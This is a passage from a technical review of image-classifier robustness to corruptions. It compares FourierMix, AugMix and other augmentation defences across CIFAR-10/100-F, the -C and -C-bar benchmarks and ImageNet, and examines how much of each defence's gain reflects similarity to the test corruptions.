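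Any smoothed classifier would suffer some of that loss. Halving a picture's contrast and then adding noise of strength $\sigma$ obscures it as much as adding noise of strength $2\sigma$ to the original. Sun and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult, because networks without certification stay accurate on them, but those networks classify the faded picture without the added noise.

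Two other results support a low-frequency weakness more directly. Sun and colleagues drew Fourier heat maps with ACR in place of error, using waves that don't change the picture's contrast. All three classifiers had an ACR below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and a much higher one at high frequencies. They also tested a network with interval bound propagation, which computes guarantees without random noise. The share of pictures it classified correctly with a radius of at least 0.25 fell from 39.1% on ordinary pictures to 24.9% on the low-frequency group, a relative drop of 36%. For a smoothed classifier with the same architecture, the share fell by 34%, from 65.0% to 42.8%. This second comparison isolates the effect of frequency less well than the heat maps do, because a radius of 0.25 is a proportionally larger change to a faded picture.

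### How CIFAR-10/100-F works

Sun and colleagues argue that the existing corruption benchmarks cover some frequencies better than others, so a good score on one may not carry over to another. They designed CIFAR-10/100-F to cover the spectrum systematically. Each test picture is an ordinary one with a random pattern added, and the pattern is strongest near a chosen centre frequency $f_c$. Its amplitude at frequency $f$ is

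$$\delta_A(f)=\frac{P(f)}{(|f-f_c|+1)^{\alpha}}\cdot U(0.8,\,1.2)$$

$P(f)$ is the clean picture's own amplitude at that frequency, with an upper and a lower limit to keep the object recognisable. The denominator weakens the pattern away from the centre, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast. $U(0.8,1.2)$ is a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Each wave also gets a random phase anywhere in the full cycle, so its light and dark bands have no relation to those of the picture. The inverse Fourier transform turns $\delta$, the combination of these amplitudes and phases, into a pattern of pixels, which a last step scales to a fixed norm $\epsilon$ and adds to the picture $x$:

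$$x_F=x+\epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{IFFT}(\delta)}{\lVert \mathrm{IFFT}(\delta)\rVert_2}$$

The centre frequency runs from 1 to 16, the exponent is 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, and the norm is 8, 10 or 12. That makes $16\times4\times3=192$ test sets for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the norm covers all three colour channels together, a typical colour value changes by 14% to 22% of its range, far more than it would under a perturbation at any of the certified radii.

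The exponent makes a large difference. One step from the centre, the denominator is $2^{\alpha}$, so the weight falls to 1/8 when $\alpha=3$ but only to 0.71 when $\alpha=0.5$:

| Distance from the centre frequency | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

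At the lowest exponent, the name "centre frequency" can mislead, because $P(f)$ favours low frequencies throughout. For a centre of 16 and $\alpha=0.5$, the weight at frequency 1 is still 0.25. If the picture's amplitude falls as $1/f$ and the limits on $P(f)$ have no effect, the picture's amplitude at frequency 1 is sixteen times its amplitude at frequency 16, so each wave at frequency 1 is four times as strong as each wave at the centre. There are about sixteen times as many waves near frequency 16, so the two frequencies have roughly equal total energy. With $\alpha=3$, a wave at frequency 1 is only 1/256 as strong as one at the centre. The high-exponent sets are therefore much better for locating a weakness than the low-exponent ones, which Sun and colleagues describe as containing noise at all frequencies.

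The benchmark revealed differences that an average over CIFAR-10-C hides. On CIFAR-10-F, when both methods used a consistency loss, AugMix did better than Gaussian augmentation at low frequencies and worse at high ones, with the crossover in the middle. At exponents of 2 and 3, ACR dipped for centre frequencies in the low-to-middle range. On CIFAR-100-F, the two Gaussian methods did worse relative to the others than they had on CIFAR-10-F.

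### FourierMix and its consistency loss

Gaussian noise mainly disturbs a photograph's high frequencies, whereas FourierMix alters each frequency in proportion to its strength in the picture. It does this with one operation on the amplitude $A$ and another on the phase $\theta$:

$$A'(u,v)=A(u,v)\cdot U(1-s_A,\,1+s_A),\qquad \theta'(u,v)=\theta(u,v)+z(u,v)$$

The amplitude limit $s_A$ takes one of five values from 0.2 to 0.6, so at the strongest setting a wave's amplitude can fall to 40% or rise to 160% of its original value. The phase shift $z$ comes from a normal distribution cut off at $\pm s_P$. For CIFAR, $s_P$ ranges from 15 to 45 degrees, and the normal distribution is so wide compared with these limits that $z$ is nearly uniform between them. For ImageNet, whose larger images tolerate more distortion, $s_P$ ranges from 45 to 135 degrees.

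FourierMix mixes several chains, as AugMix does, but each of its chains blends a spectrally altered copy of the picture with a copy altered by a random affine transformation, a geometric change such as rotation or shearing.

Sun and colleagues pair this augmentation with a loss they call hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR). For each training picture they make two FourierMix versions, and they add two different draws of Gaussian noise to each of the three pictures. The network then predicts on all six. Write $p_{j,i}$ for its prediction on noisy copy $i$ of picture $j$, $\bar p_j$ for the average over the copies of that picture, and $\bar p$ for the average over all six. The loss is

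$$L_{\mathrm{HCR}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_j\,\|\,\bar p)+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_{j,i}\,\|\,\bar p_j)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The $\eta$ term rewards steady predictions under noise, which directly enlarges the certified radius. The $\lambda$ term rewards agreement between the original image and its altered versions. The weights $(\lambda,\eta)$ are (40, 10) for CIFAR-10, (20, 10) for CIFAR-100 and (5, 5) for ImageNet. The supplement doesn't explain how the team chose them.

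### Does FourierMix fit its own benchmark?

Sun and colleagues argue that FourierMix does not overfit to CIFAR-10/100-F, since the two have "different formulations and even visual patterns". The 2021 version of the paper follows this claim with a sentence about generality that the conference version omits.

The formulas for FourierMix and CIFAR-10/100-F differ, but both add a disturbance proportional to the picture's own amplitude at each frequency. When FourierMix multiplies a wave's amplitude by 1.3, it adds a wave with 30% of the original strength. Turning a wave's phase by an angle $z$ is equivalent to adding a wave of the same frequency with $2|\sin(z/2)|$ times the original strength, or up to 77% at the strongest CIFAR setting. In CIFAR-10/100-F, the proportionality holds within the limits on $P(f)$, and the disturbance is then concentrated around one frequency. Its phases are also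 independent of the picture, whereas FourierMix starts from the picture's own phases. A network trained with FourierMix has therefore seen disturbances similar to the benchmark's, but not identical to them.

The scores give some idea of how much that practice helps. The table shows FourierMix's percentage gain in ACR over AugMix with HCR, which is the best comparison because it uses the same loss. The corrected columns divide out the gain on uncorrupted images to roughly account for better performance in general.

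| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, gain | CIFAR-10, corrected | CIFAR-100, gain | CIFAR-100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 2.9% | – | 4.4% | – |
| -C | 5.3% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| -C-bar | 6.6% | 3.6% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| -F | 11.8% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

FourierMix's results on the deliberately dissimilar C-bar corruptions are good evidence that its benefits are partly general. It gained on all ten types, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas a defence that only fitted its own benchmark would have gained on none. On CIFAR-10 the largest gains were for coloured fringes (10.3%) and lines (9.5%), neither of which looks like FourierMix's output. The smallest gain (2.6%) was for brown noise, whose amplitude falls with frequency much as a photograph's does. Brown noise is probably the closest of the ten to FourierMix's own disturbances.

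The CIFAR-100-C result is weaker. Nearly all of its 4.8% gain disappears after the correction, and in absolute terms ACR rose less on corrupted images (0.012) than on clean ones (0.013). FourierMix improved this classifier overall, but there is little sign that it added resistance to the standard corruptions.

On the spectral sets, the corrected gain is two to four times as large as on C-bar. Partial fitting would produce this pattern, but so would a defence that is more robust across the spectrum, if the test covered the spectrum more evenly. Percentages also exaggerate gains where the starting score is low. On the contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, for example, an increase from 0.200 to 0.220 is a gain of 10%, while a larger increase on pixelation, from 0.487 to 0.511, is a gain of 4.9%. The 11.8% gain on CIFAR-10-F would equal the absolute gain on CIFAR-10-C if AugMix with HCR had an average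 ACR of about 0.195 on the spectral sets. That is plausible for such strong corruptions, so the larger percentage alone is weak evidence of fitting. A better test would leave one frequency band undisturbed during training and then measure the network's robustness in that band.

### How much comes from the consistency loss

Most of FourierMix's advantage over plain Gaussian augmentation comes from the consistency loss. In the table of CIFAR-10 results below, JSD is a simpler consistency loss that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. With Gaussian augmentation, it compares noisy copies of the same image, while with AugMix and FourierMix it compares the original image with its augmented versions.

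| Augmentation | Consistency loss | Uncorrupted | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.314 |
| Gaussian | JSD | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.393 |
| AugMix | none | 0.452 | 0.385 | 0.341 |
| AugMix | JSD | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.382 |
| AugMix | HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.393 |
| FourierMix | none | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.348 |
| FourierMix | JSD | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.397 |
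| FourierMix | HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.419 |

Sun and colleagues highlight a 26.7% improvement on CIFAR-10-C, from 0.363 to 0.460. Adding JSD to Gaussian augmentation, without any spectral training, raises the score to 0.439, which is 78% of that gain. FourierMix without a consistency loss reaches only 0.388, 0.003 above AugMix. They certified 500 images for each corruption and severity, so a difference that small could easily be chance. FourierMix's lead over AugMix grows to 0.014 with JSD and 0.023 with HCR. The augmentation and the loss therefore seem to work better together, perhaps because the loss makes the network learn more from the altered images.

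FourierMix with HCR has the same ACR on uncorrupted pictures as Gaussian augmentation with JSD (0.535), so better performance on clean pictures can't explain any difference between them on corrupted ones. FourierMix still leads by 4.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 6.6% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The two are level on the high-frequency group (0.521 and 0.520), but FourierMix leads by 11% on the low-frequency group (0.384 against 0.346), where it was designed to improve robustness. The comparison can't show that the spectral operations are responsible, because FourierMix also uses geometric transformations and a different loss.

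A comparison with FACT, which mixes the amplitude spectra of two training images, comes closer to isolating the effect of FourierMix's design. When both methods used JSD, FourierMix outperformed FACT by 3.8% on uncorrupted images and by 8.3% on CIFAR-10-C. Disturbing all frequencies in proportion therefore seems to work better than altering the spectrum in just any way.

The criticism of ACR applies here too, since a consistency loss can raise ACR mainly by making the network more confident on easy pictures. The supplement includes one check on this, the share of pictures classified correctly with a radius of at least 0.25. On CIFAR-10-C that share was 53.4% with Gaussian augmentation and 60.3% with FourierMix, and on ordinary pictures it was 65.4% and 69.2%, so the improvement is not confined to pictures that were already nearly certain. But a radius of 0.25 requires about 84% of the votes,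 so we can't tell from these figures whether FourierMix also helped with the hardest pictures.

### The ImageNet results

The pattern on ImageNet is less favourable to FourierMix:

| Augmentation and loss | Uncorrupted | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| Gaussian + JSD | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| AugMix + JSD | 0.717 | 0.391 | 0.379 |
| AugMix + HCR | 0.727 | 0.390 | 0.378 |
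| FourierMix + JSD | 0.751 | 0.399 | 0.413 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.411 |

With JSD, FourierMix beat AugMix by 2.0% on ImageNet-C and by 4.7% on uncorrupted images. It beat Gaussian augmentation, also with JSD, by 1.0% on ImageNet-C and by 2.0% on uncorrupted images. Its better performance on uncorrupted images is enough to explain both gains on ImageNet-C. HCR helped on CIFAR but made no real difference here.

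FourierMix's gain on ImageNet-C-bar is larger, at 9.0% over AugMix and 4.6% over Gaussian augmentation (both with JSD), but it comes mostly from two of the ten corruption types. FourierMix raised ACR from Gaussian augmentation's 0.395 to 0.544 on brown noise, and from 0.113 to 0.227 on plasma noise, a cloud-like random pattern. On the other eight types together, it was about 2% worse than Gaussian augmentation.

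Both of these noises are strongest at low frequencies, as FourierMix's disturbances are, so this looks like benchmark fitting, even though FourierMix's developers did not design the benchmark. The smaller-than-average gain on brown noise in CIFAR-10-C-bar is evidence against that reading. The phase setting may explain the difference, because FourierMix turns phases by up to 135 degrees on ImageNet, which produces a stronger random pattern than the 45-degree limit on CIFAR. Mintun and colleagues chose the C-bar corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, but they can still resemble the disturbances used to train a later defence.

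Robustness to fog remained very low. On ImageNet fog, Gaussian augmentation had an ACR of 0.013, and AugMix+JSD and FourierMix+JSD each had 0.041. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that closing the robustness gap between high-frequency and low-frequency corruptions is still an open problem.

### What the benchmark leaves out

CIFAR-10/100-F covers a wide range of frequencies but disturbs them in only one way, by adding a random pattern of roughly even strength across the whole picture. Blur instead removes existing detail. Results on ImageNet-C illustrate why this matters. With JSD, FourierMix had a lower ACR than AugMix on defocus blur (0.315 against 0.329) and frosted-glass blur (0.384 against 0.395), although it had a higher ACR on all three kinds of noise.

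Occlusion removes all the information in one region of the image and leaves the rest intact. Rotation and changes of viewpoint move the object's parts without adding noise. Fog and low contrast fade the whole image, and the fog-noise experiment suggests that training on added noise prepares a model poorly for this. An added pattern also cannot imitate the new scenes and objects in many natural shifts.

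Even the spectral coverage is incomplete. The formula depends only on overall frequency, so the benchmark has no separate test for patterns in one direction, such as vertical stripes. Diagonal patterns on a 32-pixel grid can reach an overall frequency of about 22.6, but the centres stop at 16, and about a fifth of the points on the frequency grid lie beyond the last centre. CIFAR images are also very small, and in 2022 Sun and colleagues still described an ImageNet version as a plan.

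They call the benchmark a complement to existing tests. They warn against relying on any single leaderboard and against "corruption overfitting", meaning robustness to only a limited subset of corruptions.

### Later spectral tests

Later work has adopted spectral testing more than CIFAR-10/100-F itself, although Sun offers the test sets for download in the project's code repository, *FourierMix*. *HybridAugment++* (2023), for example, proposes another frequency-based defence but measures corruption robustness on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. The evidence for the gains on CIFAR-10/100-F therefore comes mainly from tests by FourierMix's own developers.

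The Fourier heat map is more popular, and it can produce the same overlap between training and test. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) introduced AFA, which adds a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel of a training picture. The network stores separate normalisation statistics for these unnatural pictures so that they don't disrupt ordinary learning. AFA improved the heat maps, especially at middle-to-high frequencies, but heat maps test a network on single waves, the same kind of change AFA trains it on.

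Vaish and colleagues also tested AFA more widely. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding AFA to standard training. ImageNet-3DCC is a set of corruptions that account for a scene's three-dimensional layout.

| Network | Uncorrupted | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.7 | +3.0 | +6.9 | +2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | +0.9 | +7.0 | +7.7 | +5.0 |
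| CCT (a transformer network) | +0.5 | +8.0 | +8.2 | +7.3 |

These gains are much larger than the changes on uncorrupted pictures, so better ordinary accuracy can't account for them. The ImageNet-C-bar figures need some caution because Mintun and colleagues' ten corruption types include single-frequency waves and concentric sine waves, and at least the single-frequency type is hardly new for AFA. ImageNet-3DCC is a stricter test, and Vaish and colleagues attribute the smaller gains there to its geometric changes. Even so, ResNet-50 gained five points and the transformer more than seven, which is better evidence of broad robustness than an improved heat map.

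Averaging over a whole heat map can hide weakness at low frequencies. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* divides the CIFAR-10 map into a low band, where the horizontal and vertical frequencies add up to at most 8, and a high band containing the rest. The low band has only 145 of the 1,024 grid points, so an average over the whole map gives high frequencies about 86% of the weight. A network could improve that average considerably while remaining weak at the low frequencies where certified classifiers struggle. Reporting the two bands separately, as that paper also does, avoids this problem.

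Şirin and colleagues used fog to represent low frequencies, Gaussian blur for high ones and elastic distortion for a mixture. Their CIFAR-10 networks did almost as well under fog and blur as on ordinary pictures, and noticeably worse under elastic distortion. The researchers attribute the drop to the wide range of frequencies that elastic distortion changes. But the distortion also moves parts of the object, so the result can't separate the effect of frequency from that of geometry. Added noise gives better control over frequency, while corruptions such as fog are closer to the conditions in which a classifier might be used.

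*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also extends spectral tests to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. It adds random noise in chosen frequency bands and separately removes more and more of a picture's high or low frequencies until the model's answer changes. Removing either kind of frequency changed answers, but the model's preference for its chosen answer over the nearest alternative usually shrank well before the answer changed. A test that records only right and wrong answers can therefore miss a growing weakness.

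*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) tests models with disturbances optimised to mislead them. Changing the pictures' frequencies raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average realism rating for a set of computer-generated outdoor scenes from 6.5 to 7.2. This is a worst-case test, and a defence against the random patterns in CIFAR-10/100-F might offer little protection against it.

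## Testing a defence on corruption types it was not built for

Researchers usually guard against benchmark fitting by keeping the test's corruption types out of training. For example, the defence in *VITA* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) used none of the fifteen standard types and cut one network's average CIFAR-10-C error from 27.5% to 8.9%. But excluding the algorithms used in the test doesn't exclude other algorithms that produce similar pictures. Mintun and colleagues showed that training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of each picture gave a network practice on something very like motion blur. Separating such practice from general robustness requires a measure of how similar the training pictures are to the test corruptions, and a second set of corruptions unlike those in the original test, both of which Mintun and colleagues built.

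### Measuring similarity between augmentations and corruptions

Comparing two transformations pixel by pixel is not much use, because two noise patterns from the same algorithm differ at nearly every pixel. Mintun and colleagues compare their effects on a neural network instead. They take a network trained on ordinary pictures and use its last hidden layer, the list of numbers that summarises a picture just before the network chooses a category. If $\hat f(x)$ is that list for a picture $x$, a transformation $t$ is represented by the average change it causes:

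$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if these average changes are close together.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, however, and so does a corruption type. One way to compare the two collections is to measure the distance between their averages, which Mintun and colleagues call the MMD, for maximal mean discrepancy:

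$$\text{MMD}=\lVert m_{\text{aug}}-m_{\text{cor}}\rVert$$

Here $m_{\text{aug}}$ and $m_{\text{cor}}$ are the averages of $f$ over the scheme's augmentations and over the random versions of the corruption, respectively. This distance predicts error poorly. Suppose a scheme adds impulse noise to half of the training pictures and motion blur to the other half. Its average lies midway between the two corruptions and far from both, yet a network trained this way performs well on both. When Mintun and colleagues reduced the share of impulse noise in such a mixture, the MMD to impulse noise rose steadily, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero.

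Their explanation is that networks can learn from rare examples, so a scheme only has to come close to a corruption occasionally. They therefore define the minimal sample distance (MSD), which is the distance from the average corruption to the single closest augmentation in a random sample $S$:

$$\text{MSD}=\min_{a\in S}\,\lVert f(a)-m_{\text{cor}}\rVert$$

In their experiments, $S$ contains 100,000 augmentations.

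### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues then checked whether a smaller MSD goes with a lower error. They took nine simple transformations, five geometric and four that alter colour, and used each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets as an augmentation scheme. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with each scheme and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C.

For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that MSD and error ranked the schemes identically. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur, and between 0.65 and 0.68 for fog, frost, snow and contrast. It was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the network's features may represent brightness poorly because it is a single simple property that varies a lot between pictures.

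Part of the correlation may reflect the number of transformations in a scheme. A scheme with eight is more likely than a scheme with two to be close to any given corruption, and varied training may lower errors for other reasons too. But individual transformations also had specific effects. Schemes that included solarize, which inverts pixels above a brightness threshold, were much closer to impulse noise but no closer to motion blur. Schemes that included horizontal shifts showed the opposite pattern.

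In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues varied similarity within a single defence, AugMix. They drew 100,000 of its transformations, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. About 100 of the closest transformations were enough to beat full AugMix by around one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around five points. The most distant transformations may also be the most destructive, which could explain some of that loss, but the direction of the effect agrees with the correlations.

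Published defences follow the same pattern. Patch Gaussian's training images are close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to frosted-glass blur, which behaves more like noise because it shuffles pixels at random. Part of a defence's score on CIFAR-10-C therefore reflects how closely its training images happen to resemble the benchmark's.

### How Mintun and colleagues chose the C-bar corruptions

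To find out how much of a gain survives without that resemblance, Mintun and colleagues started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise generators available online. They include warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture. The selection had four steps:

1. Generate every corruption at ten severities, all mild enough for a person to recognise the object.
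2. Assemble 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten types each, accepting only those on which an ordinarily trained network's average error is within 1% of its error on the original benchmark.
3. For each candidate, measure the average distance from its corruptions to the nearest corruption in the original benchmark.
4. Rank the 30 types by how much they add to this distance, and keep the top ten.

The second step matters because more destructive corruptions tend to be further from the originals, so choosing by distance alone would probably have picked the hardest types. It also leaves defences about the same room for improvement on both benchmarks. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 58.1% error on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, and the CIFAR-10 baseline has 27.0% and 27.1% on the corresponding CIFAR-10 benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before looking at any defence's results,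 so they did not select types on which those defences failed.

ImageNet-C-bar contains blue noise samples (scattered dark pixels), brown noise, plasma noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency waves, concentric sine waves, checkerboards, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, which distorts the picture like rippling water. CIFAR-10-C-bar shares five of these and adds circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl warp and coloured fringes.

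### Retained gain

The two benchmarks are equally hard for the baseline, so a defence's gains on them are directly comparable. Retained gain is the improvement on the held-out corruptions divided by the improvement on the original benchmark:

$$\text{retained gain}=\frac{E^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{baseline}}-E^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{defence}}}{E^{\text{original}}_{\text{baseline}}-E^{\text{original}}_{\text{defence}}}$$

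$E$ is the average error. Broad invariance predicts a retained gain near 100%, and benchmark fitting predicts one near zero. A negative value means the defence made the network worse on the new corruptions.

The table shows the retained gains, calculated from Mintun and colleagues' ImageNet results. It includes two defences not discussed above. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training images in other artistic styles, and ANT adds noise from a distribution learned by a second network, which is trained to mislead the classifier. The last column excludes blue noise samples and checkerboards, two of the ten corruption types.

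| Defence | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Retained gain | Retained gain, eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% | 1% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% | 34% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% | 48% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% | 44% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% | 17% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% | 20% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 12% | 3% |

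Patch Gaussian and AugMix have almost the same error on ImageNet-C, 49.3% and 49.2%, but AugMix keeps more than half of its gain on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Patch Gaussian trains the network on one narrow kind of disturbance, while AugMix mixes many. DeepAugment with AugMix loses more points than any defence except Patch Gaussian, which loses about as many, yet it still has the lowest error on ImageNet-C-bar. A defence can therefore keep only 55% of its gain and still provide a large real improvement.

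On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment retains 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%. All of Patch Gaussian's gain there comes from blue noise samples, on which its error falls from 42.9% to 9.0%. On the other nine corruption types, its average error is 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for the baseline.

Mintun and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder for any robust network, which could explain the lost gains. They used five models that do not depend mainly on augmentation for their robustness, including EfficientNet, a vision transformer and a large network pretrained with weak supervision. These models' errors on ImageNet-C-bar ranged from 3.4 points lower than on ImageNet-C to 1.1 points higher. For the seven defences, the error was always higher, by between 0.7 and 7.3 points. This comparison is good evidence that ImageNet-C-bar is not harder in general, but not that the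 five models are broadly invariant. They differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and training, and their better scores may largely reflect better performance on ordinary pictures.

The last column shows how much the result depends on the choice of corruption types. Without blue noise and checkerboards, the baseline error is still 57.4%, so difficulty hardly changes, but AutoAugment goes from the highest retained gain to almost none. There are reasons to be suspicious of both types. Mintun and colleagues point out that blue noise resembles impulse noise, one of the original fifteen types, and that their distance measure may have missed this. They also suggest that AutoAugment does well on checkerboards because its geometric operations leave blank areas in the image, much like the squares that a checkerboard hides.

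Even for the better defences, most of the gain comes from a few corruption types. For DeepAugment combined with AugMix, blue noise samples, single-frequency waves and concentric waves account for 85% of the improvement on ImageNet-C-bar, and the average gain on the other seven types is only two points. The figures for AugMix alone are similar, with 86% of the improvement coming from the same three types. All three add a fine or regular pattern to the image, so the defences seem to generalise mainly across added patterns, and much less to refraction, sparkles or cloud-like noise.

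This also makes a low retained gain harder to interpret. Mintun and colleagues note that ImageNet-C-bar has fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C, and suggest this as a reason for Stylized-ImageNet's weak result. A defence that protected against every kind of high-frequency disturbance, but nothing else, would also lose much of its gain. Its protection would be broader than a fit to ImageNet-C's fifteen algorithms, but still far from general robustness.

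### Near relatives among the held-out types

A held-out test is stricter when its corruptions differ more from the ones used in training. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, that difference was often small. They left out one CIFAR-10-C corruption at a time, trained a network on all the others at the same severity, and tested it on the omitted one. A software problem prevented them from applying motion blur and snow to the training data, so the results cover 13 types. Accuracy improved on 12 of them. The table lists eight, with accuracy averaged over severities.

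| Omitted type | Ordinary training | Training on the others | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 94% | −80% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% | −80% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% | −78% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 94% | −76% |
| Contrast | 82% | 90% | −45% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 88% | −40% |
| Fog | 90% | 91% | −6% |
| Brightness | 95% | 94% | +17% |

This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because similar corruptions stayed in the training set. A network that never trained on shot noise still trained on speckle and impulse noise, and one that never trained on Gaussian blur still trained on defocus and zoom blur. Brightness had no such similar corruption in the training set, and performance on it became slightly worse. Fog is less straightforward, because the training set still included contrast changes, which also fade the object. The noise in the mixture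 may have cancelled their benefit, since training on Gaussian noise alone substantially lowers accuracy on fog.

Networks trained with AutoAugment were more accurate on fog and contrast than those trained on nearly the whole benchmark, but on shot noise they reached only 78%, against 93%. Training on the other corruptions would therefore look far better than AutoAugment if shot noise were the one held out, but worse if fog were. Yin and colleagues warn that researchers can also overfit to a set of held-out corruptions, and argue that the goal should be features that stay useful across conditions.

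An older experiment, by contrast, found almost no transfer between corruptions that people would consider similar. Chen and colleagues report that in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, could not recognise pictures with uniform white noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. They add that people cannot tell the two kinds of noise apart.

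The difference from Yin and colleagues' result probably has more than one cause. Their networks trained on a dozen corruptions, including other kinds of noise, whereas those in the 2018 experiment trained on one. But training on a single kind of noise can still help against another. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise augmentation also helped greatly against impulse noise. How similar two corruptions look to people is thus an unreliable guide to how similar their effects on a network will be. The MSD avoids that problem by using a network's features, but it can also be wrong, as with blue noise samples.

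The choice of held-out types matters just as much in more recent work. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) transfer robustness from a teacher network to a student network. They train the teacher on the fifteen main ImageNet-C corruption types. The student then trains only on uncorrupted pictures from a different and more complex dataset, with an extra loss that encourages its internal representations to match the teacher's in which pictures are similar and which are dissimilar.

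Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested on the four additional ImageNet-C corruption types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. With a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, accuracy on clean and corrupted images combined rose by 4.5 points on average across three architectures. The next best transfer method gained 2.2 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2.4 points, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

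But speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions the teacher trained on. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on the remaining corruptions removed 78% of the errors on speckle noise and 80% of those on Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues state that the four additional types are too similar to the main fifteen to serve as a separate validation set. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also chose which layers to match partly by a score computed on CIFAR-100 pictures with ImageNet-C corruptions, so corrupted target data influenced the design even though the student never trained on it.

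These objections hardly affect the comparison between transfer methods, because the others also started from robust teachers and were tested on the same four corruption types. BIRD is good evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's robustness without seeing corrupted images, but weaker evidence that this robustness extends to unfamiliar corruptions. A test on C-bar would measure that better.

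### Does AutoAugment overfit to CIFAR-10-C?

The same defence can also look general or overfitted depending on how researchers measure robustness. In the 2021 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues write that AutoAugment "overfits to corruptions in CIFAR-10-C". But Mintun and colleagues find that error rises less from the original corruptions to the new ones with AutoAugment than with any other defence they tested. Sun and colleagues measured the average certified radius (ACR, where higher is better) of smoothed classifiers, while Mintun and colleagues measured the error of ordinary classifiers.

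| Training | Measure | Uncorrupted | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | ACR | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.314 |
| Gaussian augmentation + AutoAugment | ACR | 0.411 | 0.372 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary training | Error | – | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | Error | – | 19.4% | 21.0% |

AutoAugment raises ACR by 2% on CIFAR-10-C but lowers it by 3% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, so none of the gain carries over. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a large overlap between AutoAugment's operations and the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and to a lack of variety in the frequencies AutoAugment alters.

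The result looks worse than it is, though, for two reasons. First, Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two benchmarks using an ordinary network's error, and that match does not hold for ACR. Even without AutoAugment, ACR is 13% lower on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C. Second, AutoAugment also lowers ACR by 11% on uncorrupted pictures, which suggests that it makes the classifier less accurate or less confident in general.

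Dividing out that 11% loss gives AutoAugment gains of 15% on CIFAR-10-C and 9% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, a retained gain of about 57%. This correction is crude because a general weakness may not lower the radius by the same proportion on every kind of picture. But it suggests that AutoAugment gives smoothed classifiers some protection against both sets of corruptions, though too little on the new ones to make up for the general loss.

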